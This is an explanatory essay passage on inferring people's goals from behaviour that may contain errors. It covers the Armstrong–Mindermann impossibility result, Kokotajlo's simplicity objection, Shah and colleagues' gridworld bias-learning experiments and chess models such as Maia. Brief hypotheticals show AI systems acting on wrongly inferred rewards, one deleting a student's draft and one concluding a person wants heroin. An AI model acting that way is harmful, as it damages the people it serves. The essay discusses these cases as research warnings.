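### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

The flustered lover of ice seems contrived, and *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring simpler theories, is supposed to rule out contrived explanations. Theorems of this type, known as No Free Lunch theorems, usually stop applying once simple hypotheses get a higher prior probability than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether favouring simple hypotheses works here too.

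They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of the object in question. The degenerate pairs turn out to be close to the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is. The argument takes a few steps:

1. Start with the program for the simplest compatible pair (p, R).
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. The output is the policy π.
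3. Add an instruction to wrap π in a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward function that is zero everywhere.

The result is a program for the indifferent pair that is longer than the original only by the added instructions. For the greedy pair, step 3 instead builds the reward function R_π, which scores an action by whether π prescribes it, and adds a planner that picks the action with the highest score. In most programming languages, this planner needs only a short loop. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives the remaining degenerate pair.

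The length of these instructions depends on the language. One could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair requires a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which the operations above add at most c bits for some suitably small c. They acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

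The intended pair (p, R) also has a double negative, (−p, −R), of similar length. By definition, the negative of a planner satisfies −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the reversed pair is compatible with the same policy. Describing the reversed pair takes little more than adding two minus signs to the description of the original. Reversing the signs again restores the original, so neither pair's description can be more than c bits longer than the other's.

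An engineer who describes behaviour in terms of costs to minimise, rather than rewards to maximise, would naturally write down the reversed pair. The danger comes from giving its reward function to a machine that maximises whatever function it is given, and the length of the program does not indicate whether the numbers are meant to be maximised or minimised.

"Similar length" is still a weaker claim than it may sound. Simplicity priors typically halve the probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. The proof therefore allows the intended pair and its negative to differ in probability, but it shows that the difference comes from the details of the programming language and has little to do with the driver. The reviewer quoted above objected that if the constant in the submitted draft is large, an enormous number of pairs count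 as among the simplest, and asked for an upper limit on its size. The published paper leaves it as whatever seems intuitively low enough.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Counting running time as well as length would not penalise the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. It does seem to penalise the greedy pair, whose planner has to call the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this pair can be made nearly as fast if the planner has access to the code that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone also fails, because each degenerate pair has either a trivially simple planner or a trivially simple reward.

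Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture of them could still meet the requirement. For example, using the indifferent pair on weekdays and the greedy pair at weekends would allow the complexity to be divided between planner and reward in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that such a mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to expect the intended pair to be any simpler.

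### The part without a proof

This shows that the degenerate pairs are simple, but Occam's razor will lead a system astray only if the intended pair is also noticeably more complex than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. They say they could hardly do otherwise, because a formal definition of a reasonable pair would probably solve the whole problem.

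Their first argument is that human irrationality is more complicated than it feels. In *anchoring*, for example, irrelevant numbers influence people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. The intended pair has to specify how strong this effect is, for which people, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In general, the intended pair determines how far the person falls short of the best possible result in every state. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. In two of them the person never falls short, and in the third the person loses exactly one point at every step.

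The second argument is that this catalogue depends on who compiles it. In a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, Americans and Indians systematically differed in how they explained the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values. If two observers who know the same complete policy can arrive at different intended pairs, each pair must contain information that the policy does not.

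Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer aims from behaviour, without success. Armstrong and Mindermann say this failure suggests that no such way exists but does not prove it.

The draft had contained a more formal version of the conjecture. It rested on the assumption that the catalogue of errors is complex even for someone who already has the policy. The reviewer called this a strong assumption that the draft did not justify, but later found the explanation in the authors' response convincing and raised the paper's score.

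### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his work on forecasting AI, replied that the argument would prove too much, because it applies equally well to physics. Physicists explain the events of the universe, E, by finding laws L and initial conditions C for which L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π, and degenerate pairs are just as easy to construct. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law stating that E happens, or they could be E itself, with laws that do nothing.

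The arguments for the conjecture also apply to physics. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated, and they contain information that a list of events lacks, such as what would have happened if things had started differently. Physicists have been looking for them for centuries and have not finished. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that Occam's razor is no use for finding the laws of physics.

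Kokotajlo then stated what he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the person's policy. He thinks the arguments fail to exclude this possibility, and nothing in the proofs contradicts it. The proofs build the degenerate pairs from the policy, so a program for a degenerate pair must contain a program for the policy. If the shortest program for the policy works by applying the intended planner to the intended aim, every degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus some extra code.

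The shortest complete description of the ice driver's steering might be "wants to arrive safely, overlooks ice". The indifferent pair would then have the longer description "does whatever someone who wants to arrive safely and overlooks ice would do, but wants nothing". A search that tried the shortest descriptions first would find the intended pair before the indifferent one.

On this view, the complexity of human irrationality does not show that the intended pair has a longer program than the policy, because the policy is also complicated, being the product of a vast and messy brain. The extra information in the intended pair does not show this either. Even the shortest method of generating a policy contains more information than the policy alone, because it also singles out one method among many. The long search by philosophers and economists does not settle the question, because none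 of them went through all possible programs in order of length.

Kokotajlo gives an everyday case in which people do seem to infer aims by preferring simpler explanations. Someone says they care about the poor, but gives little, gives where others can see it, and gives to ineffective causes. We can keep the stated aim and add a separate excuse for each fact, or suppose that the person wants to look charitable. Many people would choose the second explanation, in large part because it is simpler.

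He nevertheless suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, because program length alone is probably the wrong measure of simplicity for a finite mind. A measure that also counts running time might do better. In his example, a universe with simple laws might contain beings who simulate ours and write down a person's policy in huge letters. "Run that universe and read out the letters" would then be a very short program for the policy, but it would take an absurdly long time to run.

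His other doubt seems more serious. Once scientists understand the brain better, the simplest account of a person may have many components that do not divide cleanly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components a machine should serve and which it should improve on, and the answer might depend on philosophical questions that no measure of simplicity can settle.

### Armstrong's answers

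Armstrong agreed that the claim about degenerate pairs has much stronger formal support than the conjecture. He defended the conjecture with an analogy to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture and a second, complicated one. The file containing both pictures must be larger if the second picture is at least partly independent of the first. The first picture corresponds to the policy, and the second to the catalogue of errors.

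Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute. If his hypothesis is true, the catalogue is not independent, because the shortest program for the policy already contains everything needed to produce the catalogue. Armstrong accepted that this was possible. But there would have to be a simple way to derive the catalogue from the policy, and he took the failure to find one so far as evidence against that possibility.

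Kokotajlo seems to be right about the logic, and the conjecture remains open. Armstrong's evidence is also rather weak, since nobody has found the shortest program for a person's policy either, and it is hard to say what follows from an unknown program. A participant in the same discussion doubted the hypothesis for a different reason. Many pairs are roughly as complex as the intended one, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the intended pair were the simplest, unless people really have a reward in their heads that drives what they do, which would have astonished the participant. Kokotajlo answered that every good scientific theory also has countless slightly modified rivals, and that a search for the simplest theory finds the original first.

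The double negative is harder for Kokotajlo to dismiss. He argued that one can invert the parts of any theory so that the changes cancel, and that Occam's razor still works in science. But scientists don't need to care which version they have. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the original paper by one of its authors, illustrates this with a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations predict. No observation could favour either theory, and using the angel theory to make predictions would do no harm. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also fit all the same observations and still lead to vastly different outcomes when a machine acts on them.

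A comment on the follow-up gives an example that doesn't need reversed signs. An AI system might conclude that someone who drinks a lot of coffee would prefer to drink less but can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, it might conclude that the person wants heroin, because they would act as if they wanted it after trying it, and that they are making a mistake by not trying it. Each theory can fit everything the person does if it is paired with a suitable account of their irrationality.

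Kokotajlo had anticipated part of this. Physicists also want to know what would have happened in cases that never occurred, and for that they need the right laws. He asks what would have happened if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the only law is that E happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so that law implies that posting the codes would have been safe.

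Two replies limit the parallel with physics. Armstrong pointed out that the complete policy already covers situations that never arise. Physicists with unlimited computing power and data, including data on such situations, would have finished their work, whereas someone who knew a person's complete policy would still have to divide it into aims and errors. Another participant observed that the history of the universe shows the same laws acting on many different states in succession. A person's policy shows a planner acting on only one aim, so to learn the planner as physicists learn laws, we would have to see what the same person did with other aims. This seems to be the most useful difference between the two problems, because we can tell from it what kind of extra data would help.

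### What the theorem leaves open

A system can still predict behaviour despite this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect prediction from the start, and every compatible pair gives the same predictions. One of the NeurIPS reviewers remarked that people usually use inverse reinforcement learning to mimic someone who is good at a task, and that existing methods do this well enough even though they may not recover the true reward. The ambiguity matters little for that purpose, but it does matter when a machine is supposed to do better than the person, as it would have to on the ice.

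The theorem also does not apply once somebody makes assumptions, and we can infer a lot from quite modest ones. Suppose the driver has the same aim whether or not the ice is visible, and chooses well given what they can see. If the complete policy is to go round visible ice and cross invisible ice, then the driver prefers the clear road and crosses the ice only because they fail to see it. We did not learn either assumption from the log, and they could be wrong, since a driver who enjoys sliding only when it comes as a surprise would behave the same way.

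Armstrong said that it takes only two bits of information to exclude the three degenerate pairs. But he expected other pairs, almost as bad, to take their place, and thought that excluding those too would amount to specifying the intended pair by hand. The driver example suggests that this is too pessimistic for a narrow task with few plausible errors, though it may well be right for a whole human life.

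Much of the later formal work is about how much of the aim remains undetermined when the planner is fixed in advance. This is the study of *partial identifiability*, which includes Skalse and Abate's results. In the village example, the system cannot learn the two extra rewards from the driver's behaviour, but they don't affect which route is best if the system has the right discount factor. So when a correct planner is fixed, the remaining ambiguity can be much milder than the ambiguity in the theorem.

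Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that their result was no reason for despair. Noisy rationality is too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak, but they hoped that a few assumptions of intermediate strength would let a system infer the rest from enough data. They mention an early attempt in which a neural network starts from noisy rationality and adapts to a person's systematic errors. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong thinks these judgements seem simple because people cannot switch off their own understanding of other minds, which is very hard to write as a program.

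Another approach is to look at how a person arrives at an action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which beats almost anything Bob could have, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls rather than folds. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that he will win. The two aims are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

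If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when those chances were high or when they were low. We would still be trusting that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. A human brain has no such labels, so we would first have to work out which activity in it represents the cards, Bob and winning.

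## Can a neural network learn the planning flaws together with the goals?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning a planner and a reward function from behaviour with no assumptions, but it allows methods that assume very little. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how little would be enough. They trained a neural network on examples to learn how a person plans, without telling it which biases the person had, and then used it to infer the person's goals from their behaviour.

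They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses it. A noisily rational model cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. A model that wrongly attributes the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

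### A planner built from network layers

Shah and colleagues write the planner as D(w, R) = π, which adds a model of the world, w, to the planner's inputs. For the ice driver, w is the map of the road with its ice patches and parked cars. Because the map is separate from the driver's aim, R, the same planner can work on many roads.

For the planner, they used a *value iteration network*, a 2016 design whose layers imitate value iteration, a textbook planning algorithm. The algorithm starts with a rough value for every square on a map and repeatedly updates them all using the Bellman equation. With each update, a square gains value if a valuable square is one move away, so the value of a goal gradually spreads across the map.

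The equation's weighted sum over neighbouring squares has the same form as a convolution, the operation that image-recognition networks use to combine nearby pixels. Another standard layer takes the maximum. Shah and colleagues stacked ten rounds of these two layers. Training sets the convolution weights, which serve as the transition probabilities P. If these weights overstate the chance that a move will go as intended, the network plans as an overconfident person would.

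The whole calculation is differentiable, so one can compute how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted actions. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can then fit the behaviour by adjusting the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both at once.

### What the network has to assume

Every version of the method assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. The code implemented this assumption by using one network for all tasks. One network could still contain a separate rule for each map, but Shah told Filan in their AXRP interview that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which makes this less likely. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, since people probably have different habits for different kinds of task. For example, a driver who overlooks ice may be very careful at junctions.

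Assuming a shared planner does not rule out the double negative, which predicts the same actions as the true planner and goals on every map. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two further assumptions, each with its own method.

The *optimal-start* method assumes that people plan nearly optimally. The network first learns to copy 7,000 simulated policies from a perfect planner. It then trains on the person's behaviour, adjusting the planner and the rewards together. Because this training starts from optimal planning, the network will probably settle on a planner with a few flaws rather than one that seeks the worst outcome.

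The *known-rewards* method assumes the researchers know what the person wanted in some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the researchers then freeze the planner and infer the rewards in the other tasks. The experiment supplied the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, though Shah spoke loosely in the interview of knowing half.

Filan suggested paying real people in lottery tickets so that their rewards are known. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility, however they feel about money.

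### Twelve simulated people in a maze

Shah and colleagues generated random 14-by-14 grids. Walls covered up to half of the squares, and seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Moves sometimes failed and sent the walker sideways.

| Simulated planner | How it behaves |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Takes the best route |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | Sets out for a large reward, but stops at a smaller one on the way |
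| Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter | Foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it |
| Overconfident | Takes the shortest path past penalty squares, underestimating the risk of slipping |
| Underconfident | Makes a long detour round penalties it was unlikely to hit |
| Myopic | Considers only nearby rewards |

The overconfident planner is like the driver who sees the ice but misjudges the grip. Each planner also had a noisy version, so there were twelve *demonstrators* (the field's word for whoever produces the behaviour) in total.

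The researchers scored each inferred reward function by computing the best plan for it and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward that plan would collect. In the table below, each of the first two columns of figures averages the paper's results over six demonstrators.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
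| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Known-rewards method | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Optimal-start method | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner that assumes almost no noise | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Without either extra assumption, the inferred rewards were nearly worthless. They scored 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, while random rewards would average about zero in these grids, according to Shah. The identical scores suggest that the demonstrators' behaviour had almost no influence on the rewards the system inferred. Alternating between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards, instead of adjusting both together, gave −3.9%.

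Methods that learned the planner with the help of an extra assumption beat the assumption of noisy rationality by 10 points (known rewards) or 7 points (optimal start). Much of this gain came from not having to know beforehand whether the demonstrator was noisy. A designer who knew this and chose between the two fixed assumptions accordingly would have averaged 85.7%, almost as much as the optimal-start method. Learning the bias itself clearly helped with noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the known-rewards method recovered more than 98% of the reward, compared with about 76% for noisy rationality.

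However, the network was a poor planner, and Shah and colleagues concluded that its approximation error "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. They measured the effect of this error by replacing the network with value iteration, slightly smoothed so that gradient descent would still work. For the optimal demonstrator, this exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-rewards method and 88.5% for the optimal-start method.

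The full results support this conclusion only for people who make no random errors. The exact planner averaged 95.8% over the six demonstrators without noise, even though it was wrong about how five of them planned. With noisy demonstrators, its average dropped to 48.1%, far below that of the networks that had adapted to them. The results do not include an exact planner that allowed for noise, which would have been the fairest comparison.

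The scoring also does little to penalise mistakes about a bias. Shah told Filan that a good score depended mostly on finding the most valuable square, and a biased demonstrator often ends up there. By this standard, a system that correctly inferred that the ice driver wants to get to work would do well even if it also wrongly inferred that the driver mildly likes ice.

### Why knowing the rewards helped so little

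The known-rewards method beat the optimal-start method by only three points on average. Shah had expected a large gain, because known rewards provide a ground truth about the biases and avoid the impossibility result. The improvement came entirely from the noisy versions of the two hyperbolic discounters, where known rewards added more than 20 points each. Over the other ten demonstrators, the known-rewards method was slightly worse, at 87.7% against 88.4%.

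Shah and colleagues believe the reason is that most of their demonstrators were close to optimal. The optimal-start method took advantage of this, while the known-rewards network had to learn planning from scratch. The network's quality probably mattered too. Even with 7,000 examples of an optimal demonstrator's behaviour and the correct rewards for all of them, it recovered only 86.9%. Knowing more about a person's aims is of only limited help to a network that cannot represent planning accurately.

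### Better predictions, worse rewards

Larger networks may not solve this by themselves, for a more general reason. A model that assumes people never make mistakes must treat buying a lottery ticket or leaving a seat belt unfastened as something the person valued. Allowing for laziness, bias and ignorance makes the model more realistic, but each allowance also adds a way to explain an action without changing the inferred goal. A model flexible enough to represent what people value may therefore also be flexible enough to predict their actions using a "reward" that does not correspond to anything they want.

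On the other hand, neural networks routinely have more adjustable weights than a problem needs and still work well on new data. *Regularisation* helps by adding a penalty during training, often on large weights, which favours smoother solutions. *Early stopping* helps by ending training when errors on a separate set of examples begin to rise. One might hope that these techniques would also lead a network to the natural explanation of a person's behaviour.

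Shah and colleagues found evidence against that hope. They moved the walls in the grids, kept the rewards the same, and checked how often each system predicted the demonstrator's next action. The results for the optimal demonstrator were as follows.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | True reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards learned together from a random start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
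| Optimal-start method | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The system with the best predictions had the worst rewards. It also predicted well on grids with new walls, so it had not simply memorised its training examples. An engineer who used accuracy on new grids to decide when to stop training, or which system to keep, would have chosen the one that had learned nothing about the demonstrator's aims. Its planner was already trained with a small penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty might have changed the result somewhat, but no test of predictions can rule out the double negative.

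Regularisation can help if the penalty refers to a particular way of planning. Filan proposed penalising the distance between the network's weights and those of an optimal planner. Shah thought this would be easier to control than the optimal start, whose influence depends on the length of training and the size of its steps. Stopping training early after an optimal start has a similar effect, because it limits how far the planner can move from optimal planning. Both methods can help because they assume that people plan well. The planner still has to change somewhat during training, since with no change the optimal-start method would have been the same as assuming optimality, and its average would have been 67.0% instead of 86.4%.

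A penalty could also favour explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, like the ones people give of each other. Nobody knows how to write such a penalty as simply as a penalty on large weights. If a machine had to learn it from people, the designers would need a way to check that it had learned the right one, which is the original problem.

The reward function can be too flexible as well. Shah discussed a machine that watches someone eat cake and infers that the person does not care about living long. Filan objected that the same person also puts on a seat belt. Shah replied that a system which assumes perfect rationality could explain both behaviours by concluding that people mind dying in violent accidents but not from the effects of eating cake. More data on the same person would only lead the system to make finer distinctions.

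### Shah's view in 2020

Shah began the project believing that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so the main task was to give it the right one. By the time of the interview, Shah no longer believed this and was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. Shah hoped instead for systems that try to help, and that ask questions, read, and check their plans with people. Such a system would get much less than a fifth of its knowledge of people's wishes from watching them perform the task.

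Shah had also come to accept much of the case for noisy rationality, although this model treats a person's repeated mistakes as independent random errors that happen to be the same each time.

Filan pointed out that many human errors are mistakes about the facts, whereas the experiment gave the system a correct map and put all the errors into the planner. Shah answered that the network could learn a distorted idea of how moves turn out, but the distortion had to be the same in every grid. This would fit a driver who overestimates the grip on all icy roads, but not one who misses a particular patch because it lies in shadow.

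### Does the bottleneck still hold?

Neural networks have since become much better planners. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, found that the original design reached the goal in well under 40% of 100-by-100 mazes. They attribute this to its small number of layers and its use of the same weights for every square, even though a step towards a wall has a different result from a step across open floor. Their version, which has up to 5,000 layers and computes the weights separately for each square, solved nearly all of these mazes. However, they trained it to copy shortest paths, so it remains to be shown that such a network can learn the flaws in how people plan.

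*Supervised Reward Inference* uses tasks with known rewards to train a network that infers the reward function directly from a person's behaviour, without modelling the planner. When its developers reran the 2019 gridworld test, this approach recovered almost all of the available reward for every type of demonstrator, using the same total of 7,000 tasks with known rewards, 2,000 of them for validation. The data therefore contained enough information about the demonstrators' aims, but the older method failed to extract it. The developers suspect this was because the older method approximated the planner first and then searched backwards through the approximation.

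A network trained with known rewards can even infer the aim of someone who does the opposite of what they want. In one simulated task, a robot arm circled a point on the far side of the table from its true goal. Three standard imitation methods ended up further from the goal than they had started. After training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each, the supervised network scored 0.93, where 1 means being at the goal throughout. With 80 tasks and 100 situations each, it scored 0.50.

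So the 2019 bottleneck no longer applies when researchers know the aims in many similar tasks and want to infer only the aim in the next one. But this method doesn't describe the person's limits, and we would need that description to decide whether to warn the ice driver or slow the car automatically. The method also works only on the kind of behaviour it was trained on. If all the drivers in the training data had overlooked the ice, the network would probably mistake a thrill-seeker's crossing for another oversight.

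Where nobody knows the aims, better networks have not removed the ambiguity. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks to learn a reward function together with the person's beliefs about how the world works. They found that a high reward for an action cannot be told apart from false optimism about its results without a prior on beliefs, and they chose

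P(θ) ∝ exp(λ × Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a)),

where θ stands for the reward and the beliefs together, and P̂ is the probability that the person is supposed to have given to what actually happened next. A large λ means that the person understands the road well, so the crossing must reflect what they want. A small λ leaves room for a mistake. Somebody has to choose λ, and Wei and colleagues say that their prior reduces the ambiguity only "to some extent". They tested the method on simulated robots, mainly to obtain policies that perform well.

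### Attempts with real people

Researchers working with human data have mostly let the network learn the reward and specified the form of the planning limit themselves. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer people's goals together with a limit on how long they compute. In tests on routes, human utterances and human chess games, their model predicted behaviour at least as well as a model that assumes noisy rationality.

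*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. One network learns a reward function by distinguishing the participants' actions from simulated ones. Several planners share this reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for drivers. Each planner uses a learned estimate for any reward after its last step. Another network estimates how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

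| Model | Pedestrian actions predicted | Driver actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Learned reward, one fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Learned reward, depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Variable foresight clearly improved the predictions, although copying the participants directly still worked better. The inferred rewards changed much less. Those inferred with unlimited and variable foresight had a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, nearly as high as between two training runs of the same model. This suggests that the rewards are stable, but both models could still be wrong about what participants wanted, since even in a game with points they may care about something else.

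The limits were harder to estimate than the rewards. Kim and colleagues measured how much each driver's planning depth changed near another vehicle, but this measure was only weakly reproducible when they retrained the model (reliability of 0.17 to 0.28). Learning the reward first and the planning depths afterwards also predicted actions better than learning both at once, so their successful version does not use the fully joint learning that Shah and colleagues had tried.

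People's behaviour can also change as they learn. A driver in their first northern winter may cross the ice in December and go round it by February. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human errors, including attempts to learn them, treats a person's policy as fixed over time. The record may also lack something the person knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) warns that the inferred rewards may then be misleading. It develops a way to estimate how much could be missing and tries it on treatment records from intensive care. A doctor may respond to a patient's colour or breathing that nobody wrote down, and a network trained on the records would then have to attribute the treatment to a flaw in the doctor's planning or to a goal the doctor never had.

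## Does a model that predicts people's mistakes know that they are mistakes?

A model can predict a mistake accurately without representing it as a mistake. The networks that copied Kim and colleagues' pedestrians and drivers were not given these people's goals. They may still have learned to distinguish aims from errors, if the distinction helps with prediction.

"Knowing" that something is a mistake could mean three things. In the weakest sense, the model's outputs predict the mistake. In a stronger sense, someone can read the mistake, or the person's skill level, from the model's internal states. In the strongest sense, the model uses the difference between mistakes and correct actions to act better than the person when asked to.

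Chess is a good place to look for all three. The rules fix the aim, computers play far better than any person and can score every move, and websites record enormous numbers of games. Some people play to relax or to try out a new opening, so we are still assuming that players want to win, but this is much safer than any assumption about a commuter on an icy road.

### Predicting moves at each level of skill

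Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, loses more games when it looks fewer moves ahead, but its mistakes differ from the ones people make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether depth-limited versions of Stockfish could imitate weak players. Every version matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players, and the strongest version available was the best at predicting even fairly weak players.

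Their alternative was Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict a person's next move. Each network learned from 12 million games on the website Lichess between players in one 100-point rating range, with the ranges running from 1100 to 1900. Ratings rise with wins and fall with losses, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. Each network uses the current position and the last few moves, without looking ahead, to predict the move that a person at its level is most likely to play.

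Stockfish matched at most 41% of human moves, and Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. At their best, the Maia networks matched 51% to 53%, and each network did best on players rated near those it had learned from. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a search through possible continuations, the match rate fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Later versions use one network for all skill levels and give it the players' ratings as input. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) checked how this network's predictions change when only the rating changes. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with the rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% when each skill level had its own network. In about 22% of positions, the network predicted a weaker move up to some rating and the best move from there on. The rating at which the prediction switches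 is an estimate of the level at which players stop making that mistake.

Maia-3 holds the current record for predicting human chess moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that it matches 57.1% of moves on a test set where Maia-2 matches 52.0%. No model can get close to 100%, because even the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that bad moves are harder to predict than good ones, and so did Tang and colleagues. A position may have one good move and twenty bad ones, and people who choose a bad move do not all choose the same one. But Maia predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did, and Maia-2 improved on Maia.

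Predicting which move someone will play is different from predicting whether it will be a mistake. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network for the second task, using the chess engine Stockfish to label a move as a *blunder* if it reduced the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, its predictions were correct 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also received the ratings, the remaining time and Stockfish's score for the position. They had also tried to detect blunders with the Maia networks, but the specialised network, trained on the engine's labels, did far better. A model can therefore be good at reproducing mistakes and comparatively poor at detecting them.

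### Why a copy can play better than the people it copies

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to continue the written records of chess games. Each network saw only games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and none received ratings or scores for moves. The networks limited to 1000 and 1300 still played at a level of about 1500, measured in games against Stockfish.

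They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks among the moves to which the network gives high probability. The usual method raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the program plays each move as often as the people in the data did. As τ approaches 0, it always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

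Suppose 40% of players find the best move in each of two positions. In the first, the other 60% split evenly among six bad moves, so each gets 10%. In the second, all 60% make the same tempting but bad capture.

| Temperature | Best move played when the errors are scattered | Best move played when everyone makes the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
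| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors but makes shared errors more frequent. As with noisy rationality, the method works only where the best action is the most common one. The program applies the same arithmetic in both cases, and the network needs no information about which moves are mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect copy at temperature τ = 1 can't outperform the best player in the data, because it is an average of all of them. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. They also found that lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but the improvement was very uneven, with large gains in a few positions. That fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

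The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above their level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data were not varied enough, and they found that moves in common positions varied less when the rating limit was higher. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with random errors added, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Most of the mistakes that remain at 1500 may be ones that players at that level share.

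The original Maia networks may show a mild version of the same effect. They also output the single most likely move, and most of them were best at predicting the moves of players rated slightly higher than those they were trained on. For example, the network trained on players rated 1500 was most accurate for players rated 1700.

### Slips, personal flaws and shared flaws

Lowering the temperature acts like a vote among people, so it removes both random slips and flaws that are systematic in one person but absent in most others. It therefore can't separate slips from systematic flaws. If one player always overlooks backward knight moves and another always overlooks long diagonals, a vote among many such players corrects both errors. The improvement shows that people's errors differ, but to find out whether one person's errors are random, we would need many decisions by that person in similar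 positions.

The vote also assumes that everyone has the same aim, which is reasonable in chess. On the road, a model trained on a thousand drivers' logs would go round the ice if most of them did. This would correct the driver who never notices ice, but it would also overrule drivers who cross it because they are in a hurry or enjoy sliding. If almost nobody could see the ice, the model would confidently drive across it.

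Models that imitate people reproduce some of their flaws. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams that combine a human-like player with a chess engine, compared Maia's moves with Leela's to look for known human biases. Maia was more likely to play captures and checks, as people do, while Leela was more likely to play on the edges of the board. But Maia did not show people's supposed reluctance to move pieces backwards. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's results also suggest that different people tend to blunder in the same positions. Among positions that had occurred more than ten times, a network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered, compared with 50% for guessing.

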